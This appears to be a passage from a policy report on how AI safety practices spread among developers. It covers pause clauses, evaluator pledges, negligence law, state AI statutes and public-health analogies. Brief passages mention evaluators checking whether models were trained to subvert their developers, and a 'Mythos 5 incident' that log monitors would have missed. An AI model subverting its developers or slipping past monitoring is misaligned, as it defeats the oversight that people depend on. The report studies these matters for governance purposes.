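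These clauses refer only to rivals at or near the frontier, so a careless company with weak models doesn't trigger them. Anthropic's policy also has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it promises a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily a delay. Anthropic's practice therefore depends on its most careful rival for measures that are easy to match, and on its least careful frontier rival for measures that require a delay. If other companies copied both clauses, the easy measures would spread quickly through the industry, while the others would wait until every frontier company was willing to adopt them.

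### Whether a lone pause helps anyone

The companies reply that pausing alone would achieve nothing, or make matters worse, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Anthropic adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of it.

A company's excuse that its rivals would carry on without it is stronger when the technology is more dangerous. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, the first to build one decides the outcome, and each would have only a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%. If one developer drops out, it falls to about 86%, which is hardly a reason for a company to shut down. If each of the three instead has a separate 1% chance of causing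 a catastrophe, one dropping out cuts the total by a third, from about 3% to 2%. A company that uses this excuse is therefore relying on a very bleak estimate of the risk, and if it believes that estimate, it has a strong reason to want governments to stop everybody. GovAI similarly said in early 2026 that Anthropic's own reasoning implied it should lobby more energetically than it was doing.

A pause can also influence people outside the race. GovAI thinks a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted collective action in a way that a published report admitting high risk would not. Williams and Freund were still less worried than others about the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to keep it.

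A leading developer can slow down a little on its own, without having promised to, and stay in business. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule in late 2026 and put off the first training stage of its next model by six weeks. This doesn't refute the companies' argument, because a delay of weeks sets a company back much less than the open-ended pause in the old policy.

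### The pledges of late 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development deliberately, though not asking for a slowdown itself. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic's retreat was based on the same reasoning, and Kaplan signed the statement, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

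The same month, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, which would test advanced models before release.

Then, on 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. The quick agreement looks like a cascade, with each leader unwilling to be the one who hadn't agreed. Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted all frontier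 companies to take part, with evaluators who have no other significant business with the company, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control. The conditions gave outsiders a specific standard for judging the companies' conduct, which the safety frameworks had mostly not provided.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on safety controls and audits, which is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. Still, one of the signatories, xAI, is near the bottom of the ratings, and the frameworks had not made it noticeably more careful. All six signatories are American, and none of the four graded companies without a framework signed.

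OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November were the first real test of the September pledges. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether anyone would notice if they did. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

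These terms are better than any OpenAI had offered the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, whose work lasted six days. They still fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised, as thezvi points out, and of full editorial control. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If the accord becomes the standard by which companies expect to be judged, a weak promise by six companies may have replaced a stronger one by two. A pilot may also grow into something better, as thezvi hopes.

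By 30 November, the companies were asking for legislation. Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans and for developers to prove their safeguards before each step. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws or real enforcement.

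David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He objects that a large company can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. This is a real drawback of getting every developer to follow a norm. It applies less to rules that cover only the strongest models, and Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

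### Companies outside the norm

One argument for spreading safety norms is that as more developers adopt them, the holdouts become easier to monitor, pressure or exclude. This is plausible for companies that train frontier models, since there are few of them and journalists, customers and governments know who they are. It is much less plausible for people who modify open-weight models, because agreement among large companies doesn't reduce the number of people who can modify them.

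Social pressure to adopt a safety norm works on companies that want to be accepted by those that follow it. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that a new norm always competes with existing ones, and Mistral already offers an alternative. It told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's method penalises open models, that its business customers can build in the controls they need, and that a "handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe" is a danger in itself. Critics can't shame a company for breaking a norm that it publicly rejects on principle. Some customers will choose Mistral because it rejects the norm, and its rivals' safeguards may also send it business.

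This can keep a norm from being adopted by every company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers who want unrestricted models spend a billion dollars a year, divided equally among the companies that sell them, and that staying outside the norm costs each such company 300 million in lost contracts. With eight outsiders, each earns 125 million from these customers and would do better to join. Companies keep joining until three are left, each earning 333 million and with no reason to join. Getting the last holdout to join would take a penalty of more than a billion. The norm would have cut the number of unrestricted suppliers from eight to three, which would do a lot to prevent accidents at the five that joined but almost nothing to stop a determined attacker.

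Staff could sort themselves in the same way. If careful people prefer careful employers, Amodei's habit of publicising their reasons speeds up the sorting as well as the copying. Companies that want to hire careful people improve their safety practices, but a company that doesn't want them loses the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision and can hire people who find safety rules tiresome. No evidence yet shows which effect is larger.

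Developers outside the safety commitments are easier to influence when another institution controls something they need. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require safety audits of the AI they buy, most strictly in health and defence, and make clear that frontier suppliers need explicit insurance for AI risks. A company would then have to meet the standard to win the contract, whether or not it cared about its reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the idea to research. A laboratory that alone submits its safety claims to hostile checking takes on documentation work and delays that its competitors avoid. If conferences demanded such evidence from everyone, that disadvantage would shrink. Both measures work only if the developer wants something from the institution that sets the condition. A developer that gives its model away, sells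 mainly at home and doesn't care about publishing in those conferences would lose little by not complying.

### Concerned staff inside careless companies

Better practice might also spread to a careless company through its own employees. Some safety researchers have planned for a developer that talks about AI risk but does little about it, with perhaps ten employees who take it seriously. Those ten couldn't delay a release, but they could run safety measures that use little computing power and require almost nothing from colleagues, since managers would quickly cancel anything that slowed other people's work. They could also gather evidence of danger to show their managers.

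Even a small improvement at the least careful companies can matter. In the earlier example with ten developers, raising care by 0.05 units at the worst two reduced total risk more than making the middle two perfectly safe. That gain cuts each careless company's chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8.9%, which is about what one might hope for from a small team with a modest budget.

Researchers who doubt the idea reply that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. The most likely exception is a program that reads logs of the company's own AI use after the fact, but even this requires other teams to hand over the logs. In Anthropic's tests, such monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Estimates of the team's share of the company's computing power range from 0.3% to about 3%. Managers may forbid it to publish, keep it away from sensitive projects, or conclude that people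 who worry about AI cause trouble and stop hiring them. Many concerned employees have left such companies because they found the work unpleasant or thought they could do more elsewhere.

An internal team at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The episode suggests that noticing a problem is often easier than getting anyone to act on it. OpenAI has many more than ten people who worry about safety, and a careless company would probably handle such a warning worse.

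People outside can make the insiders' work easier by designing methods that a team with little money and no authority can use. If a careless company leads the race, a more careful rival may reduce total risk more by producing methods the leader's staff could use than by perfecting its own safeguards. If careless and careful companies are level, the insiders' time is probably best spent on their own employer's systems, which only they can access, because researchers elsewhere can do the general research.

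## Reasonable care in law

A developer that ignores its employees' worries, its competitors' example and its customers' safety concerns may still have to defend itself in court, even if it never signed a safety commitment. Judges and juries look at what other companies do when they decide how careful a defendant should have been, so they can hold a developer to a practice that most others adopted voluntarily.

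### A lawsuit against a mid-tier developer

Suppose ten mid-tier developers sell models of similar ability. Seven of them run a test, costing about $200,000 per model, that shows whether a user can get help with hacking by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. An eighth company knows about the test and skips it. A criminal uses this trick on its model and shuts down a hospital group's computers, causing $40 million in losses, and the hospitals sue the company for negligence. In American law, they must prove four things, each as more likely than not: duty, breach, causation and damage.

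The company owed the hospitals a duty of care if it should have foreseen that its carelessness could injure people in their position. It will object that it had no dealings with them and that a criminal did the harm. Courts often accept that objection, but less readily when the precaution is meant to prevent that crime. Courts have ruled on few such claims against AI developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her negligence claim go ahead. The parties later settled, so the court never decided which precautions would have been enough.

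Breach means taking less care than a reasonable company would. Learned Hand, an American federal judge, turned this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the test and the repairs it prompts would have cut the chance of such an attack from 2% to 0.5%, they would have saved $600,000 on average, three times their cost. If they would have cut the chance by less than half a percentage point, skipping them was reasonable.

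Industry custom matters because nobody in the courtroom knows these percentages. Seven competitors with similar products weighed the danger against the price of the test and decided to pay for it. Their choice is evidence that the danger was foreseeable, the test is practical and a company of this size can afford it.

Industry custom also removes a legal advantage of not testing. A developer that runs a test, gets an alarming result and releases the model anyway has created a record that will hurt it badly in court. Until a test is customary, a company may therefore be safer from lawsuits if it skips the test. Once most of its peers run the test, skipping it is itself evidence of carelessness.

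The hospitals must also show causation, meaning that they would have escaped the attack if the company had run the test. On the figures above, the test would have prevented three attacks in four, so the hospitals would probably succeed. But the company may reply that the criminal would have switched to one of the two other developers that skip the test. If half the criminals whom the test would have stopped would have switched, the chance that it would have saved the hospitals falls to 37.5%, and their claim fails. A court might find this defence too speculative, but the burden of proof is on the hospitals.

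A less effective test leads to the same problem even if nobody switches. If a test would have cut the chance of an attack from 2% to 1.2%, it could have been worth its price. But it would have prevented only four attacks in ten, so no victim could show that it would probably have prevented theirs.

A claim requires damage. In the example, a company that skips the test has a 98% chance of never facing such an attack, and if it never does, it owes nothing.

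### The T.J. Hooper

A victim has a harder case if few companies in the industry take the precaution. Hand dealt with this situation in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow.

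The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater after the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* received neither forecast. The only radios on board were the masters' own and didn't work, and the tugs' owner had not checked them. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening report.

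The owner could point out that most of the trade did not supply radios either. Hand answered that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts ultimately decide what care is required, and some precautions are so important that a defendant can't excuse leaving them out by showing that everyone else left them out too.

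*Catastrophic Liability* applies the case to AI and describes going without a radio as common practice at the time. In the opinion, however, Hand found no custom either way, and one shipping line did equip its tugs. He wrote that where some had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right "and the others too slack". He therefore did not strictly need his broader statement about whole trades to decide the case. This is encouraging for the spread of safety practice, because a precaution may acquire legal weight long before a majority adopts it. Later victims can compare the defendant with a single respected company that takes the precaution.

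Hand limited his ruling to tugs that tow long strings of heavy barges, which can hardly manoeuvre once a storm arrives. He also stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable. A mid-tier developer could similarly argue that a test designed for the strongest models is unnecessary or too expensive for its own. Later courts have cited the case hundreds of times, but they don't often find a whole trade negligent, and in 1996 a federal appeals court said a court needs good reason to do so. Washington state's Supreme Court did so in 1974, when it held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

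The lost barges leaked and their pumps failed, and Hand thought that sound barges would probably have survived. He still held the tugs' owner liable, jointly with the owner of the barges. By the same reasoning, a developer might have to pay part of the hospitals' loss even if the hospitals' computer security was poor.

### When common practice is poor

Custom can protect a careless company as well as expose it to liability. If seven of the ten developers had skipped the test, the defendant would have cited them in its defense. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that seven committed to nothing on internal audits. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. A developer that did none of these things could truthfully tell a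 court that it was following normal practice.

The victim's best reply would be to point to companies that do more. In risk governance, which covers matters such as audits, oversight and who makes decisions, the median company scored 20%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 75%. So for many of these precautions, there is a company that thought them necessary, as there was with the radios. Where even the best companies do little, as with safeguards against losing control of AI, the victim has no such company to point to and must persuade the court that the whole industry has lagged.

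Better average practice can therefore raise the legal standard, while poor average practice can hold it down. The effect is stronger where courts give more weight to custom. American medicine is an extreme case because courts have mostly treated the profession's customs as the standard itself.

### What happened when states changed the standard for doctors

For a long time, many American states judged doctors by the customs of their own area. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) reports that this "locality rule" also required patients to find a local doctor to testify, which was difficult because few doctors wanted to accuse a colleague. From the 1960s onwards, most states replaced the rule with a national standard. Doctors in areas with poor care then had to meet the standard of doctors elsewhere without having agreed to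 it. This makes the reform the best available test of whether common practice can bind people who never chose it.

Frakes compared states that switched with states that did not, before and after each change. After a state switched, the gap between its use of various heart and childbirth procedures and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%. He found no change in patients' health, so doctors may have become more alike without becoming better. A later study, *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and two co-authors, 2015), found that local surgery rates also moved towards national ones, especially in rural counties.

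*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) examines whether care improved, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005, when about 14 states adopted the national standard. It separates states that began with worse results than the national average, where the new rule demanded more of doctors, from states that began with better results, where the rule arguably allowed them to do less. The table shows how five measures of poor care changed after the switch, so a minus sign means an improvement.

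| Measure of poor care | States that began worse: basic comparison | States that began worse: with further controls | States that began better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −7.6% | −9.0% | +5.2% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −47.4% | −22.3% | −1.4% |
| Avoidable admissions where doctors have little choice about admitting | −54.5% | −27.2% | −1.1% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −12.6% | −28.6% | −4.3% |
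| Preventable complications of delivery | −40.3% | −42.0% | +11% |

The low-quality states improved on every measure, though the size of some improvements depends heavily on the method. The high-quality states mostly did not get worse. Deaths there rose by about 5%, but most of the rise came before the law changed, so the law was probably not the cause. The main sign of decline there was an 11% rise in delivery complications.

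States that start with bad results often improve anyway, because those results were partly due to chance. Frakes and Jena looked for such a trend in the years before each reform and didn't find one, which makes this explanation less likely. Still, 14 states are a small sample, and these figures come from a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed. In the journal version, Frakes and Jena (2016) conclude more cautiously that quality "may improve" when the law requires more, and they find no evidence that it falls when the law requires less.

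A separate conference paper, *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access*, found the same one-sided pattern in each region's mix of doctors. The share of surgical specialists rose where it had been below the national average but did not fall where it had been above it.

Changing the amount of money at stake had much less effect. Nearly thirty states limit what patients can recover for pain and suffering, which makes up over half of a typical award. Frakes and Jena found no statistically significant change in any of the five measures after states adopted these limits. Their estimates ranged from −2.2% to +0.8%, and they could rule out a worsening of more than about 7%. They explain that where custom is the standard, doctors who follow it are already safe from most lawsuits, so the size of the penalty hardly matters. A law that only enforces custom reinforces existing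 practice, whether that practice is good or bad.

If the four least careful of the ten equally capable AI developers in the earlier example responded similarly, closing 30% of their distance to the average, total risk would fall from 22.1% to 6.1%. Careful companies would not have to improve, since their existing practice would serve as the standard for the others.

Several differences make such a response less likely among AI developers. Doctors hold licences, work where their patients live and can't treat anyone anonymously. Doctors and injured patients are also numerous enough for lawsuits to be routine. But doctors generally have insurance that pays the damages, which may be another reason limits on awards changed so little, and AI companies may have more to lose directly.

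Frakes and Jena also suggest that the reform may have worked by showing doctors, through a national standard, what good practice elsewhere looked like, rather than by frightening them. If so, a legal standard would help most with developers that have misjudged a danger and least with those that knowingly accept it.

### AI laws and the companies below their thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically on frontier AI. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, reports that New York also has a threshold of more than $100 million in computing costs. Changes to New York's law, the RAISE Act, brought it closer to California's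 SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as "overhauled".

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports, report serious safety incidents and, in Illinois, register with the state. California's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars in damage. That threshold is far below what this report calls a catastrophe, so the law also covers events that several mid-tier companies could cause.

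Illinois' SB 315 goes further than the others by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to do so. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, which outside ratings mostly cannot. Two law firms put the start of the audits in 2028 but differ on when most of the law takes effect. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gave 2027 for most of it and 2028 for the audits and transparency reports.

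The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and no minimum revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate other models with equivalent abilities, taking into account factors such as whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Mistral signed it in 2025 but still had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute last graded it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

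| Law | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Revenue over $500 million | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | Audits from January 2028 |
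| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | No revenue threshold | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |

The three American laws don't cover a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, however careless it is, though the EU's presumption does. A developer that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $100 million a year has some duties in California and Illinois, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model uses too little computing power to reach any of the thresholds.

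Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws will therefore cover more developers as spending rises. But training is also becoming more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 10²⁵ two years later. A developer willing to stay two years behind could then reach abilities that once took enough computing power to trigger every law in the table, without triggering any of the American ones.

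Negligence law has no such threshold, so victims can sue a developer that is too small for any of these statutes to cover. The statutes could help those victims, because a court could learn what careful developers do from the frameworks, reports and audits that large companies publish. The small developer would reply that its business is different. The outcome would probably depend on how closely the court compares it with the large companies.

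### Whether following a standard gives protection

Meeting an accepted standard helps a developer in court, but American courts don't usually treat compliance as a complete defence. In 2013, a federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a defendant was negligent. A company could therefore sign every safety commitment, follow its own framework and still lose if a court found the framework inadequate.

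California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered AI developers a firmer guarantee. State-approved private bodies would have certified developers, and certification would have given them some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This could attract companies that care about lawsuits but not about their reputation. But certifiers competing for customers might set their standards at or below existing practice. A certificate would then protect companies from the argument Hand used against the tugs, that an industry's common practice can itself be negligent. The evidence from medicine suggests that such a scheme would improve safety only if it required more than the weaker companies already do.

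The American statutes punish violations lightly. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that it's still unclear what would count as a violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% or more under the EU's rules. Because the fine is for breaking the company's own promises, it also gives companies a reason to make vague ones.

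According to McDermott, the Illinois bill gave victims no right to sue under the Act itself. They would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the company's documents as evidence.

In Europe, signing the Code helps a developer with the regulator but doesn't protect it from claims by people it has injured. The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can also presume a likely defect or causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive allows claims against an importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. It compensates only individuals, so the hospital group in the example could not use it. It also exempts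 free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Where liability stops working

American law may apply to a foreign developer but be impossible to enforce. Crowell & Moring point out that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. But a victim who wins a judgment may be unable to collect from a company with no American assets, because courts in its own country may refuse to enforce it. A victim may do better to sue a local business that hosts the foreign model or builds products on it. If such businesses feared liability, they might refuse to use models from careless developers. Governments could also refuse to buy from those developers.

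This pressure does little about a model that anyone can download, and whoever removed its safeguards is probably anonymous.

The original developer is easier to find. *Catastrophic Liability* proposes a rule from nuclear power, under which plant operators remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to secure the plant adequately. Applied to AI, the rule could make a developer liable for misuse of a model that it released knowing others would easily strip its safeguards. That would reach some of the least careful developers directly, but a court would first have to accept the comparison, even though releasing a model to the public is lawful and leaving a reactor unguarded is not.

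Even a defendant that appears in court can lose only what it has. Suppose that a $200,000 test halves the chance that a model causes $100 billion in damage, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. The test prevents an average of $1 million in damage. For a developer with $2 billion in assets, however, a 1-in-50,000 chance of losing everything in a judgment costs only $40,000 on average. Even if the test removed all of that liability, the developer would save money by skipping it. The gap between the test's value to society and its value to the developer grows with the size of the disaster and shrinks with the developer's wealth. Liability therefore puts the most pressure on rich frontier developers and the least on poorly funded ones that could do as much harm.

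Nuclear power had the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped an American operator's liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry could obtain. *Catastrophic Liability* observes that the cap ensured that victims would be paid quickly but did not limit the possible damage. Compulsory insurance could still help with AI, because an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to insist on precautions.

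The difficulty of proving causation further weakens the threat of liability. In the hospital example, the company's expected loss from skipping the test is $800,000 if every victim sues and wins, four times what the test costs. If fewer than a quarter of victims recover their losses, skipping the test is cheaper for the company, even though running it would be better for society. Victims of a pandemic would find causation much harder to prove than the hospitals would, because they would have to show that someone made the virus deliberately, that an AI model helped, which model it was, and that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm.

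Above all, a court acts only after somebody has suffered harm. The barges sank in March 1928 and the appeal ended in July 1932. In that time, an AI developer might release dozens of models, and the disputed precaution might be out of date before the judgment. The delay is tolerable for ordinary accidents because there are many of them and each ruling serves as a warning to the rest of the industry. Companies running hacking tests already have such a warning from the break-ins of July 2026, so they would find it hard to argue that nobody could have thought of checking the internet connection.

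A catastrophe could be the first case of its kind and leave nobody able to sue, and the managers most likely to cause one may be those who least believe it is possible. The law requires audits and incident reports before any harm has happened, whatever managers believe, but for now these requirements mostly apply to the largest companies.

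## Evidence from public health and other hazardous industries

The audits and incident reports that new AI laws require are too recent to show whether they change how the least careful developers behave. Epidemiologists and industrial safety bodies have worked on a similar problem for decades, and some have measured whether the worst cases improved along with the average.

### Rose's population strategy

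Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, argued in the 1980s that medicine paid too much attention to people at high risk and too little to everybody else. He compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. Pressure varied about as much within each group, but the whole London distribution was higher. Knowing why one civil servant had higher pressure than a colleague would not explain why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads. Rose wanted to lower the population's average, for instance by changing what everyone eats. He calculated that a drop of 10 mm Hg across the whole population would prevent about 30% of the deaths due to blood pressure.

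This "population strategy" relies partly on the fact that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In data that Rose used, mothers under 30 had a 0.7 in 1,000 chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, against 13.1 in 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But the younger group had 78% of all babies, and about half of those with the syndrome.

That argument applies poorly to AI because there are so few developers. In the earlier example of ten equally capable developers, it would take about 2,000 of the careful ones to contribute as much risk as the two least careful. Rose's other argument, that the extremes of a population shift with its average, matters more here.

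Rose and Day's *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990) used standardised data on adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. For four measures, it compared each population's average with the share of its people above a fixed cut-off. The correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Rose and Day concluded that the distributions of such measures "move up and down as a whole".

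Heavy drinkers raise a population's average consumption, so part of the correlation between that average and the number of heavy drinkers could be automatic. Rose and Day therefore also compared the number of extreme cases with the average of everyone else. A harder problem is that they compared different populations, not one population before and after a change. A country with little hypertension may always have had little, so the correlation doesn't show whether a campaign that lowers average blood pressure elsewhere would also lower it among the people at the extreme.

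### Too much and too little

All four of Rose and Day's measures concern excess, but a careless developer takes too little care. *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys* (Razak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) examined both excess and deficiency. It used surveys of 524,380 women in 65 low- and middle-income countries for body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), and of 316,465 women in 44 of those countries for haemoglobin, which is low in people with anaemia.

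| Condition | Cut-off | Populations compared | Correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High alcohol intake | 300 ml a week or more | 52 | 0.97 |
| Obesity | BMI of 30 or more | 52 | 0.94 |
| Hypertension | 140 mm Hg or more | 52 | 0.85 |
| High sodium intake | 250 mmol a day or more | 52 | 0.78 |
| Obesity | BMI above 30 | 65 | 0.97 |
| Underweight | BMI below 18.5 | 65 | −0.82 |
| Severe underweight | BMI below 16 | 65 | −0.61 |
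| Anaemia | Haemoglobin below 12 g/dL | 44 | −0.68 |
| Severe anaemia | Haemoglobin below 8 g/dL | 44 | −0.55 |

The minus signs mean that a higher average goes with fewer cases of shortage. The correlation is weaker for shortage than for excess, and weakest for the most severe shortages. This may be partly because rare conditions have little effect on the average, but underweight and anaemia are not rare, and their correlations were still weaker than the one for obesity.

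Over a decade or more, severe underweight did not fall in 60% of these countries, while obesity rose in 90%. Razak and colleagues describe the very thin as a "left behind population". They point out that the causes of severe underweight, mainly poverty, differ from those of obesity, so no single measure aimed at the average could deal with both.

One finding from public health is that the standard deviation of BMI grows by about 0.3 for each unit that the average rises. If carefulness among AI developers followed a bell curve and spread out in the same way, raising the average by one unit would raise the least careful of ten developers by just 0.54 units or so, and the least careful of a hundred by about 0.25. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how the spread of carefulness changes over a long period.

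### Programmes that help the better-off first

Frohlich and Potvin (2008), in *The Inequality Paradox*, object that a programme for the whole population can widen the gap between groups, because people with more money and education are better able to use it. The evidence suggests this depends on the type of programme.

In *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues collected 12 systematic reviews of public health measures in rich countries. A review of 18 studies found that media campaigns against smoking did more for people of higher social status, and six studies found the same for workplace smoking bans. Free folic acid supplements narrowed the gap in the one study available. Raising the price of tobacco narrowed the gap between income groups and between occupations, though one review found that it widened the gap between education levels. Reforms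 that gave employees more control over their work did more for people in lower-status jobs.

Lorenc and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they had not read the underlying studies and had no data on many types of programme. Some programmes have similar effects across social groups. In a summary table from *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, three of four studies of combined tobacco policies, such as taxes together with smoking bans and advertising, found equal effects.

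Publishing a safety method resembles a media campaign, since it helps developers who have the staff and motivation to use it. A free tool that works once installed resembles the supplements, and a charge for skipping a precaution resembles a tobacco tax. If the comparison holds, free tools and charges should reach careless developers better than published information does. But compulsory rules can also work best for those already better off, as the smoking bans did.

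An intervention can help the people who are worst off even if it widens the gap between them and everyone else. If a campaign cuts smoking by 10 percentage points among graduates and 2 points among everyone else, inequality rises but both groups are healthier. For AI risk, whether the least careful developers take more care than before matters more than whether they fall further behind the leaders.

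### Why drinkers might move together

Alcohol researchers have the most developed theory of why a population's extreme would follow its average. In the 1950s the French researcher Sully Ledermann noticed that deaths from cirrhosis rose with a country's average alcohol consumption, which puzzled him because ordinary drinkers don't die of cirrhosis. He proposed that drinking always follows the same kind of distribution, so heavy drinkers' consumption rises and falls with the average.

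In 1985, the Norwegian researcher Ole-Jørgen Skog supplied a mechanism. He saw drinking as a social activity in which people adjust to their friends, who adjust to theirs, until almost everybody indirectly influences everybody else (Raninen, 2020, *The theory of collectivity of drinking cultures*). Governments, especially in the Nordic countries, used the idea to justify alcohol taxes and sales limits that applied to everyone, after earlier policies such as Sweden's rationing system had concentrated on problem drinkers.

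The theory has looked weaker since the early 2000s, when researchers found harm from alcohol rising in some places where average consumption was falling. *Age-specific trends in risky drinking in Germany* reports that risky drinking fell in most age groups up to 2018 but binge drinking rose among the youngest and oldest. *Changes in Alcohol Consumption during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the heaviest drinkers in eight European countries drank more in the first months of the pandemic, while other people's drinking changed little. Skog's mechanism may be weakest when people are cut off from their usual company, as many were during lockdowns, although the study didn't test that explanation.

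Researchers disagree partly over what counts as a collective shift. *The decline in youth drinking in England* notes that some require only that all groups move in the same direction, while others require changes of roughly equal size. Skog himself expected light drinkers to change proportionally more than heavy ones. Raninen adds that properly testing the mechanism would require many years of data on who drinks with whom, which has been almost impossible to collect.

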